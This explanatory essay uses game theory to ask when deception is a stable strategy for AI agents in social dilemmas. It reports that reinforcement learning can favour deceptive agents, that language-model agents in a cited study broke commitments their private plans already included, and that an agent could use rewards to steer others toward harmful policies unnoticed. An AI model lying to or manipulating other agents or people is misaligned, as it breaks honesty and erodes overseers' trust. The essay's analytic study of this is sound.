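# When deception is a stable strategy for AI agents in social dilemmas

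## Social dilemmas, deception and what makes a strategy stable

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off when everyone does. Suppose four agents hold ten coins each and can pay them into a shared pool, which an organiser doubles and splits equally among the four. One agent promises the others that it will pay in all ten, but keeps its coins while the other three pay. The pool of 30 becomes 60 and everyone receives 15, so the three contributors finish with 15 coins each and the agent that broke its promise finishes with 25. Each agent would have finished with 20 coins if all four had paid, and with 10 if nobody had.

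Before asking when that kind of conduct lasts, we need to establish what game the agents are playing, whether the fourth agent actually deceived anyone, and what "lasts" means.

### The games

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward) and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). When one player defects on a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff), with T > R > P > S. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980 used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses the same values in a tournament between language models and classical strategies. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector,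 so defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to follow this argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Two players who follow it earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

The coin example is a public goods game, the version for groups. Each coin an agent pays in comes back to it as half a coin (two coins split four ways), so keeping a coin always leaves that agent half a coin better off, while the group as a whole loses one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how free-riding induces others to free-ride until nobody contributes, and many experiments with people show this collapse after several rounds. Contributions in the standard version are anonymous, so an agent that kept its coins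 can falsely claim to have paid.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a more general test, which they take from earlier work on learning. A two-player game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. With the usual numbers, 6 > 5.
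- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition covers the two motives for defecting. If T > R, the motive is greed, because exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it. If P > S, the motive is fear, because a player that meets a defector does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Chicken (say T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, and the Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear.

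The difference matters for false promises because fear can make agents defect, but only greed gives them a reason to break a promise their partner believes. Suppose a player promises to cooperate, and its partner believes this and cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, the player then gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, it gets more by breaking its word.

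So far, cooperation has been treated as a single move. In most real situations, cooperating takes many actions over time, and an agent has to learn how to do it. Leibo and colleagues define a *sequential social dilemma* to cover these cases. It is a kind of Markov game, in which a shared state changes step by step with the agents' actions and each agent collects rewards along the way. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The researchers pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The researchers then play the cooperating and defecting policies against each other and average the long-run rewards to estimate R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these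 estimates satisfy the four conditions when play starts from at least one state.

In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and regrow after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. The shooter earns no points directly for this. Over 40 million steps of trial and error, agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce or removals lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught.

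Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering it is defection, since aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack it is hunting together. A payoff table leaves out this difference, since both games can reduce to the same prisoner's dilemma. Learning difficulty also matters for deception, because an agent has to learn how to deceive.

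### Defecting, lying and deceiving

In the game Gathering, an agent that tags a rival with its beam defects without deceiving anyone. When apples run short, tagging the rival gives the agent time alone with them, as *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) explains. The agent has no channel for messages and hides nothing. It learns by treating the other agent as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other is learning.

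An agent deceives another when it intentionally causes the other to hold a false belief that it does not hold itself. Researchers have formalized this definition in causal terms, which makes intention testable in trained systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) compares several close variants and makes a few points that matter for games. An attempt that fools nobody is not deception. On at least one widely discussed definition, keeping alive a false belief that the victim would otherwise have dropped is deception too. Deceiving also doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag to make the thief think the house will be empty, or deceive a listener by saying something true to suggest something false, which philosophers call paltering. Someone who passes on an honest mistake misleads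 others, but many philosophers would not call that deceiving.

Lying differs from deception. On the traditional definition, a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. It is still a lie if the listener sees through it. For games, it is more useful to define a lie more loosely, as any message that does not match what the sender believes or intends. This definition includes insincere promises and allows for lies to robots. The traditional definition rules out lying to anything the speaker takes to be a non-person, even though anything that can have beliefs can be deceived.

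Concealment is a borderline case of deception, because an agent that doesn't disclose its contribution may simply be private. In remarks collected on the page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. Ellin allows that deception can be inadvertent, but his test works well for games if we also require an intent to mislead.

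Promises need the most care because an observer cannot tell from an agent's actions alone whether a broken promise was also insincere. An agent breaks a commitment when it takes an action other than the one it publicly announced, and an observer can count how often this happens. The agent is insincere if it did not intend to take the announced action when it made the announcement. *When Agents Lie* (2026) separates the two by recording language-model agents' private plans as well as their public commitments. When these agents broke their commitments, their private plans overwhelmingly already included the deviation. This is good evidence that the agents lied, but weaker evidence of deception, because it doesn't show whether the other agents believed the announcements.

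Applied to the shared pool, the distinctions come out as follows.

| What the agent does | Defects | Lies | Breaks a promise | Deceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces that it will keep its coins, and keeps them | yes | no | no | no |
| Promises to pay and means it, then changes its mind after the others have paid | yes | no | yes | no |
| Promises to pay while planning to keep its coins; nobody believes it | yes | yes | yes | no |
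| Promises to pay while planning to keep its coins; the others believe it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions, truthfully, that it has always paid before, so that the others expect payment again; keeps its coins | yes | no | no | yes |
| Threatens to keep its coins unless the others pay, though it would pay anyway; they believe it, and all pay | no | yes | no | yes |

Whether the second row involves deception depends on when the agent changes its mind. If it does so before the others pay, and stays silent so that they keep expecting its coins, it has started to deceive them by maintaining a false belief. The last row shows that an agent can also deceive without defecting. There, the deceiver cooperates and the group ends up with the best total.

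### What "stable" can mean

Deception can be stable in several senses, and a strategy can be stable in one sense but not another. The weakest sense, Nash equilibrium, concerns incentives at a single moment. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. The definition does not cover how agents would reach an equilibrium, or what happens if some of them drift to an alternative that does equally well.

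Drift alone can undo some equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a game with two strategies, here called A and B, in which two A-players earn 2 each and every other pairing earns both players 1. Everyone playing B is an equilibrium because a lone A-player also earns 1, but this equal payoff also lets A spread by drift. Once A-players make up a share ε of the population, they earn 1 + ε on average while B-players still earn 1, so A takes over.

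The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter notion in the early 1970s. Write π(σ, μ) for what strategy σ earns against strategy μ. Then σ is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, if for every other strategy μ one of these holds:

1. π(σ, σ) > π(μ, σ)
2. π(σ, σ) = π(μ, σ) and π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ)

A strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if a rare newcomer does worse against it than it does against itself. If the newcomer does equally well, the established strategy must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against one another. B fails this second condition because it earns 1 against A, while A earns 2 against itself. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition because defecting against a defector earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not ESSs, and some games have no ESS.

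Neither notion describes any actual process of change. For that one needs a rule by which agents revise what they do, and the oldest is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is what that strategy currently earns, and f̄ is the population average. Strategies that earn more than the average spread, and those that earn less become rarer. The equation began as a model of biological reproduction, but it also describes imitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it follows if each agent looks at another agent at random and, when that agent earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

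In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, let x be the share of cooperators. Cooperators earn 3x on average and defectors earn 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is negative for every mix, so cooperation dies out and the average payoff falls to 1. A state where dx/dt is zero is a *rest point*, and here the rest points are x = 0 and x = 1. Universal defection is stable because the population returns to it after a few cooperators are added. Universal cooperation is a rest point only because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses, and a single defector is enough to end it. A population in which no agent has yet tried deceiving may look stable for the same reason.

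Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) describe different behavior in the other two dilemmas in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. In Chicken, cooperators and defectors coexist at a cooperator share of (S − P)/(T + S − R − P), which is one half with the numbers above, and the population returns to that mix from any other. The Stag Hunt numbers also give one half, but in that game it is a tipping point above which everyone ends up cooperating and below which everyone ends up defecting. A strategy can therefore be stable at a certain share of the population, or stable if enough agents already use it.

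Much current work uses a noisier rule of imitation. Under the Fermi rule, an agent that compares itself with another copies the other with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs count. With β = 0 the agent tosses a coin. With β = 1 and a payoff gap of 2 it copies the better earner 88% of the time, and with very large β always. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) lists the rule among the commonly used models of evolution in a population. For large populations and small β it reduces to the replicator equation, apart from the speed of change.

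Noise matters a good deal in small populations. Traulsen and colleagues calculate the chance that a strategy takes over a population of 20 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator among 19 defectors has a 0.4% chance of taking over, compared with 5% by pure luck. A lone defector among 19 cooperators takes over only about 19% of the time, even though defection dominates. Equilibrium analysis alone would not show that a strategy bound to win in theory usually dies out when it first appears, and wins only because it keeps reappearing.

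### Populations that never settle

Some populations have no resting place that they reach. Let one population send messages and another receive them. Senders either speak honestly or deceive, and receivers either trust or check. Compared with honesty, deceiving earns a sender an extra *a* if the receiver trusts and loses it *b* if the receiver checks. Compared with trusting, checking loses a receiver *c* if the sender was honest and earns it *d* if the sender deceived. With x as the share of senders that deceive and y as the share of receivers that check, the replicator equations are

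dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − (a + b)y]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[−c + (c + d)x]

This is the general form for two populations with two strategies each, and *The κ-Deformed Calogero–Leyvraz Lagrangians and Applications to Integrable Dynamical Systems*, a mathematical physics paper, uses the same form. With a = b = 2, c = 1 and d = 3, deception spreads while fewer than half of the receivers check, and checking spreads while more than a quarter of the senders deceive. If most senders start out honest and most receivers start out trusting, deception spreads first, followed by checking. Deception then stops being advantageous and declines, checking is no longer worthwhile, receivers go back to trusting, and deception returns. The quantity xᶜ(1 − x)ᵈyᵃ(1 − y)ᵇ stays constant throughout, so the two populations return exactly to where they began and repeat the cycle. The cycle surrounds a Nash equilibrium at x =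 1/4 and y = 1/2, but the populations do not converge to it.

Surprisingly, the share of deceivers averages c/(c + d) over a full cycle, a quarter here, regardless of the senders' own payoffs. Doubling the penalty *b* lowers the average amount of checking from a half to a third but leaves the average amount of deception unchanged. This result calls for caution because the perfect loops are particular to the replicator equation. Another learning rule could spiral in towards the middle, and in a small population chance would sooner or later wipe out one of the strategies. Still, the example shows that deception can fail to last as a stable strategy without disappearing.

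A single population with three strategies can cycle in the same way, as in rock-paper-scissors, which has no ESS. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) models societies of AI agents in which strategies could cycle like this. Deceivers can exploit truth-tellers, investigators can expose deceivers, and truth-tellers do better than investigators because they don't spend resources on checking.

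A strategy's stability also depends on which agents interact. When agents on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours, payoffs of T = 2.8, R = 1.1, P = 0.1 and S = 0 lead to universal defection within a few generations. If T is 1.2 instead, cooperators and defectors coexist, and some patches alternate between the two, even though defection still strictly dominates.

### Why the question arises for AI

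These tools come from economics and biology, and they apply to AI systems because of how developers train those systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. If misleading another agent reliably leads to more reward, training will favour doing so, whether or not anyone wanted a deceptive system.

AI agents also increasingly interact with one another. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews methods that let learning agents reward each other, with the aim of encouraging cooperation in social dilemmas. These rewards also let one agent shape the goals another learns. Most of the research surveyed assumes nearly identical agents, but an agent competing with the group could use rewards to teach the others policies that harm them, without their noticing.

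Researchers have since tested language models in these games. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and collected almost 32,000 decisions together with the models' stated reasons. In *When Agents Lie*, every model ranged from almost never breaking its commitments to almost always breaking them, depending on the game. Since each model's behavior varied so much between games, the payoffs look like a better starting point for explaining it than the model's character.

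## Costless messages: when lying and believing can persist together

A lie deceives only if the receiver believes it. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) states this as a formal condition: no message can deceive a receiver whose beliefs are the same whatever message arrives. Deception can therefore persist only while messages still change the receiver's beliefs. Belief is hardest to explain for *cheap talk*, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody.

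### A free promise in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose one player can say "I will cooperate" before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If it plans to keep its word, it earns 3 when its partner cooperates and 0 when its partner defects. If it plans to defect, it earns 5 when its partner cooperates and 1 when its partner defects. Either way it wants the partner to cooperate, so if some message made cooperation more likely, both honest and dishonest senders would send it. A partner that understands this learns nothing from the message. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the sender's words have no connection to its plans and the receiver ignores them.

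The partner in this example would have defected anyway, since defecting has a higher payoff against either move. But the argument also covers partners that would like to cooperate. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) proves it for a Stag Hunt between two groups, where normal groups prefer peace if they expect peace and bad groups always attack. A bad group gains from facing a peaceful opponent, and so does a normal group that has decided to attack out of fear. Since every sender wants the same peaceful reply, costless messages don't change the outcome.

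Free messages can have more effect while a population is still changing. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes a "secret handshake," in which a few newcomers to a population of defectors send a signal that hardly anyone else uses and cooperate only with partners that send it too. The newcomers do as well as everyone else against defectors and better with each other, so they spread. Players in the model also see some of a partner's past actions, and in one class of prisoner's dilemmas the handshake leaves cooperation as the only stable outcome. Without this information about past actions, an agent could copy the signal, defect, and earn 5 from every cooperator it met.

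### When interests partly agree

Talk is more credible when misleading the listener would hurt the speaker. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and does not know an applicant's ability. If able applicants enjoy the demanding job and less able ones would be miserable in it, applicants tell the truth and the company can believe them. If everyone wants the demanding job because it pays better, every applicant claims to be able and the company learns nothing from the claim.

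*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases between these extremes. Suppose the sender knows how much work a joint project needs, and the receiver decides how much to do. The sender always wants somewhat more work than the receiver would choose if it knew the true figure. Exact reports cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the sender would exaggerate to any receiver that believed them. But the sender can credibly report a range that contains the figure.

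Suppose the amount of work needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each player's loss is the square of the distance between the work done and the amount it wants. The sender wants b = 0.1 more than the receiver does. Lecture notes from Columbia University solve the same problem with the bias on the receiver's side. Adapted to a biased sender, their equation makes each range 4b longer than the one below it, so two ranges must have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The receiver does the midpoint of whichever range it hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the true figure is 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Above 0.3 it prefers to say "high". Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low", because "high" would overshoot what it wants by more than "low" falls short, so it has no reason to lie.

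Three ranges are possible only if b is below 1/12, and when b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. More generally, Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver does better on average as the players' preferences become more similar, provided the players coordinate on the most informative equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist.

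### How much honesty belief requires

A receiver often cannot tell what a particular sender wants, but it may know how often a certain message turns out to be true. Let p be the share of honest agents among those that send the message. Compared with ignoring the message, acting on it gains the receiver g if it is true and loses it l if it is false. On average, believing earns

pg − (1 − p)l

which is positive when

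p > l / (g + l)

With g = 2 and l = 3, the threshold is 0.6. If 70% of senders are honest, believing earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 per message. If only half are honest, it loses 0.5.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov derive the same kind of cutoff for their Stag Hunt. Compared with defecting, a receiver who cooperates gains R − T if the sender's promise to cooperate is true and loses P − S if it is false. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), both equal 1, so the threshold is one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is 3 − 5 = −2, so cooperating because of a promise never raises the receiver's payoff in a single round, even if every promise is true. A false promise can only exploit partners who have some further reason to return cooperation, such as a preference for fairness or a habit of reciprocating.

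Because of the threshold, each liar's success depends on how many others lie. Suppose that 61 of 100 senders are honest. Receivers gain by believing messages, so they believe them, and all 39 liars benefit. If two more senders start lying, the honest share falls to 59% and receivers no longer gain by believing. Lying then stops working for all 41 liars, and the honest senders suffer too because nobody acts on their true messages.

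Receivers also tolerate many more lies when each one does them little harm. If a false message lowered the receiver's payoff by 18 instead of 3, receivers would believe messages only if at least 90% of senders were honest.

### Lies, deception and bluffs

Receivers that allow for lying make it harder to say what counts as a false belief. A receiver that gives a promise a 70% chance of being true has not simply made a mistake if the sender breaks it. Sobel deals with this by comparing the belief a message produces with the beliefs that other messages would have produced. He separates four things:

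- A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning excludes what the sender knows to be true.
- A message is *deceptive* if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth.
- A message is *damaging* if another one would have led the receiver to a better decision.
- A *bluff* is deceptive behavior that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the truth.

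A letter of recommendation that overstates a candidate's ability contains a lie, but deceives nobody if every reader discounts it by the right amount. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand is bluffing without lying, because a bet has no agreed literal meaning. A true message can also harm the receiver. In the project example, if the amount needed is 0.32, the sender truthfully says "high" and the receiver does 0.65. If the sender had falsely said "low", the receiver would have done 0.15, which is closer to what it wanted.

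### Four kinds of lie in evolving populations

In *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019) simulated agents that learned by imitation whether to lie and whether to believe. In their game, a sender rolls a die and reports a number, and a receiver guesses the roll. If the guess is correct, both players get 0. If it is wrong, the sender gets s and the receiver gets r, either of which can be negative. Receivers that believe the report guess the reported number, and those that disbelieve it guess one of the other five at random. The guess is therefore always wrong when the receiver believes a lie or disbelieves the truth, and wrong four times in five when the receiver disbelieves a lie.

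The signs of s and r when the receiver believes a lie define four kinds of lie. The results below come from populations of 500 to 1,000 agents, in which each agent played both roles and tended to copy agents that earned more.

| Kind of lie | Sender | Receiver | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | gains | loses | Most senders lie and most receivers disbelieve |
| Spiteful | loses | loses | All senders tell the truth and all receivers believe |
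| Altruistic white | loses | gains | Most senders lie and most receivers disbelieve |
| Pareto white | gains | gains | Depends on the payoffs; lying and believing are common if the sender gains at least as much as the receiver |

The believing threshold helps explain why black lies become so common. By believing a true report, the receiver avoids the whole loss, but disbelieving a false one avoids only a fifth of it on average, because the receiver will probably still guess wrong. This makes l a fifth of g, so believing is the better choice if more than one report in six is true. The game's only equilibrium for black lies therefore has five senders in six lying and five receivers in six disbelieving. The simulated populations did not settle on these proportions. With r = −0.5, the share of agents that both lied and disbelieved rose quickly to about 90% as s increased from zero, and then rose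 slowly towards 100%.

The one exception occurred when the sender's gain was tiny, around 0.01. Nearly all agents then lied and nearly all believed, even though the lies harmed the receivers.

In the result for altruistic white lies, senders lie for their own benefit. They want the receiver to guess correctly, but most receivers disbelieve them, and a disbelieving receiver can guess correctly only if the report is false.

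Lying and believing are most stable together when the lies are Pareto white lies. Both players want a wrong guess, so a receiver that believes a lie has no reason to become suspicious. The players can also get the wrong guess if the sender tells the truth and the receiver disbelieves it, and this was the more common pattern when the receiver gained more than the sender.

### Why the side with more at stake can lose

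*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) simplifies the game by replacing the die with a coin and keeping senders and receivers in separate populations. Agents copy only others in the same role. The sender wins if the receiver guesses wrong, and the receiver wins if it guesses right. With a coin, disbelieving a lie always gives the right answer, so g equals l and the threshold is one half. Lying spreads while more than half of the receivers believe, and belief declines while more than half of the senders lie. In an infinite population, the shares of liars and believers cycle forever, much like deceiving and checking in the earlier example.

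In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side and the cycling stops. The outcome depends on the ratio

γ = (b_r + c_r) / (b_s + c_s)

where b is what a player gains by winning, c is what it loses by losing, and the subscripts stand for receivers and senders. In very large populations the receivers win if γ is below 1 and the senders win if it is above 1. In other words, the role with more at stake loses. Larger payoff differences make agents copy winners more readily, so the role with more at stake changes faster and tends to settle on a single strategy first. The slower role still has both strategies available and moves to the one that exploits its opponents.

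When the senders win, the population ends up about half the time with liars facing believers, and otherwise with truth-tellers facing receivers that never believe them.

This mechanism may also explain the exception Capraro and colleagues found. With r = −0.5 and s = 0.01, a wrong guess lowered the receiver's payoff by fifty times as much as it raised the sender's. Half of the initial reports were true, well above the one in six that belief requires, so believing could take over long before lying did. By the time lies were common, there may have been no disbelievers left to copy.

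However, Vieira and Fontanari's equations show that a few disbelievers could invade a population of liars and believers. This population lasts in their simulations only because agents cannot copy an extinct strategy. Agents that occasionally tried something new would rediscover disbelief. The model is also too simple to support the paper's suggestion that subtle, low-risk manipulation on social media works better in the long run than high-stakes deception.

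### What costly signals change

If promises that take no effort or resources to make are worthless, an agent might try to prove its intentions with a signal that does take them. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) traces this idea to two models from the 1970s. In Michael Spence's model, able workers get an education to show employers their ability. In Amotz Zahavi's, animals show their fitness through handicaps, such as the extra-large antlers a strong deer grows. Both models depend on the signal being easier to send for the type it is supposed to identify. The *single-crossing condition* is a precise version of this requirement.

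In the prisoner's dilemma, charging every agent the same fee for a signal cannot deter deceivers without also deterring honest agents. Suppose receivers cooperate only with agents that pay the fee, and agents that don't pay end up in mutual defection and earn 1. Before the fee, an honest agent that convinces its partner earns 3, so the signal is worth 2 to it. A deceiver that convinces its partner earns 5, so the signal is worth 4 to it. A fee of 3 would therefore drive out the honest agents and keep the deceivers.

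With the Stag Hunt payoffs, the signal is worth 3 to an honest agent and 2 to one determined to defect, so a fee of 2.5 deters only the defector. When T exceeds R, a condition called greed, deceivers will pay more than honest agents for the same trust, so a signal works only if it costs deceivers more. In the prisoner's dilemma example, it would have to cost deceivers more than 4 and honest agents less than 2. A deposit of 5 that an agent loses by defecting would satisfy both conditions.

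Honest signalling can also be wasteful. If signalling takes 1.5 points from each honest agent, they keep only half of the 3 points they earn by cooperating. In the standard model that Sobel describes, every type except the lowest is worse off than if the receiver had known the truth.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that even tiny costs could make talk partly informative if they were higher for hostile senders. But their proof seems to have a gap. For most of the costs it covers, the sender attacks after sending its reassuring message, and a rational receiver that anticipated this would not cooperate.

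Lying itself can also reduce a sender's payoff. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose work Sobel's paper on lying discusses, study senders who face a larger penalty the further their claim is from the truth. These senders still exaggerate. Rational receivers correct for the exaggeration and learn the truth, but it deceives any receivers that take the claims literally.

### Deceiving rational receivers

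Lies can succeed even against fully rational receivers who know how often senders lie. In the earlier case with g = 2 and l = 3, suppose that 70% of senders are honest regardless of payoff, the other 30% always lie, and receivers can't tell them apart. Believing a message earns a receiver 0.5 points on average and disbelieving it earns nothing, so receivers should believe every message, and every lie succeeds. This is deception by Sobel's definition, because the liars could have told the truth. Kartik and colleagues reserve the word for beliefs that are wrong given how senders actually behave, and equilibrium rules out such beliefs. The disagreement is mostly about words, because a receiver that believes a lie loses 3 points under either definition.

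Perhaps the 70% stay honest because they share the receiver's interests. In a model by Morgan and Stocken, which Sobel also describes, some senders want what the receiver wants and others are biased. The unbiased senders make messages more credible, which gives the biased ones more opportunities to deceive.

Checking can have a similar effect. In an example from Kristóf Madarász, a sender earns B by reporting good news but incurs a larger penalty P if the news was bad and the receiver audits the report. Senders with bad news are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when receivers audit a share B/P of good-news reports, which is a quarter if B = 2 and P = 8. In equilibrium, these senders lie some of the time and receivers with low auditing costs audit. If the senders lied less often, fewer receivers would find auditing worthwhile, and senders with bad news would again gain by lying.

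Agents that simply copy whoever earns more have no such reason to stay honest. As long as receivers believe messages, liars earn more than honest senders, so other senders copy them. This continues until the share of honest senders falls below the threshold and receivers no longer benefit from believing.

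## Deceivers among conditional cooperators, and the cost of deceiving

A false promise in the prisoner's dilemma can exploit only partners that have some reason to return cooperation. Conditional cooperators have such a reason, because they cooperate with agents they believe are cooperative and defect on everyone else. Biologists and economists often explain lasting cooperation by this selectiveness, which leaves known defectors with little to gain.

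The same selectiveness gives defectors a reason to hide. When cooperators refuse known defectors but sometimes misjudge them, a defector benefits from posing as a cooperator, provided the cost of deception is not too high. If everyone else cooperated unconditionally, a defector would receive cooperation without posing. The cost of deception is what a deceiver spends on planning, concealing and maintaining the false impression, excluding punishment such as fines from an institution that exposes deceivers.

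### Cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, model a very large population whose members meet at random and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Each agent follows one of three strategies:

- A *conditional cooperator* tries to cooperate only with other cooperators.
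- An *honest defector* always defects and does nothing to hide it.
- A *deceiver* always defects and pays d per round to hide it.

Conditional cooperators mistakenly cooperate in a share s of their interactions with honest defectors. A deceiver passes as a cooperator with probability q. When it fails to pass, conditional cooperators still cooperate by mistake with probability s, so they cooperate in a share Q = q + (1 − q)s of their interactions with deceivers. Each cell below gives the average payoff per round to the strategy on the left.

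| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a deceiver | Against an honest defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | b − c | −cQ | −cs |
| Deceiver | bQ − d | −d | −d |
| Honest defector | bs | 0 | 0 |

To find out which strategy can invade which, compare what a lone newcomer earns with what the established agents earn from each other.

1. Among conditional cooperators, everyone earns b − c. A lone honest defector earns bs. McNally and Jackson assume that bs is smaller, so honest defectors cannot invade.
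2. A lone deceiver among conditional cooperators earns bQ − d, so it invades if bQ − d > b − c. Since 1 − Q = (1 − q)(1 − s), this is the same as d < c − b(1 − q)(1 − s).
3. Among deceivers, everyone earns −d. A lone honest defector earns 0, so honest defectors always invade.
4. Among honest defectors, everyone earns 0. A lone deceiver earns −d and a lone conditional cooperator earns −cs, so neither can invade.

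In the second step, c is what the deceiver saves by not cooperating, and b(1 − q)(1 − s) is the benefit of cooperation it loses when its partners detect the deception. Deceiving is advantageous if c exceeds b(1 − q)(1 − s) by more than the cost of deceiving.

The paper illustrates this with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Conditional cooperators then earn 1 from each other, and an honest defector among them earns only 0.3. If a deceiver's disguise works 80% of the time (q = 0.8), Q is 0.84 and the deceiver earns 1.26 − d, so it invades whenever d is below 0.26. If q = 0.5, Q is 0.6 and the deceiver earns 0.9 − d, which is less than 1 even if d = 0. With these payoffs, deceivers can't invade if their disguise works less than about 58% of the time.

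Deceivers do not last in either case. When q = 0.5, they cannot spread among the cooperators. When q = 0.8 and the payoff lost by deceiving is small enough, they replace the cooperators. Honest defectors then replace them, because with nobody left to fool, hiding only lowers a deceiver's payoff. Cooperation does not easily recover, because a few cooperators among honest defectors lose 0.1 per round to their own mistakes and start to spread only once they make up more than an eighth of the population. A strategy that is present only briefly can therefore change the population permanently.

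### When common deception works less well

Deceivers can persist only if something limits their spread as they become more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators get better at spotting deception when they encounter more of it, and they set q, the probability that a deception succeeds, to one minus the deceivers' share of the population. A lone deceiver then fools everybody, while hardly any deception works when almost everyone is a deceiver.

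A lone deceiver among cooperators now earns b − d while the cooperators earn b − c, so it always invades if deceiving costs less than cooperating. A lone cooperator among deceivers loses only cs, while the deceivers lose d, so cooperators can invade if d > cs. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its own payoffs give this one.) The two strategies can therefore settle into a stable mixture. Honest defectors cannot invade it as long as

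b(1 − s)x² > d

where x is the cooperators' share. The left side is the value of the extra cooperation that a deceiver receives and an honest defector does not.

Solving the model for b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 shows how much the cost of deception matters.

| Cost of deception, d | Share of cooperators in the stable mixture | Payoff to every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 81% | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 68% | 0.56 |
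| 0.10 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | 36% | 0.21 |
| below 0.05 | no stable mixture | 0, after honest defectors take over |

Lowering the cost of deception increases the number of deceivers but reduces what each deceiver earns, because they have fewer cooperators to exploit and succeed less often with each one. When the cost is below 0.05, deceivers earn more than cooperators whatever the proportions of the two, so they eliminate the cooperators they depend on and then lose to honest defectors. Deception also never starts if it costs more than cooperating, so it is stable here only at intermediate costs.

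This result relies on q falling automatically and without reducing the cooperators' payoffs. If cooperators learned more slowly, or if vigilance reduced their payoffs, the stable mixture would contain more deceivers or might not exist.

### Evidence from primates

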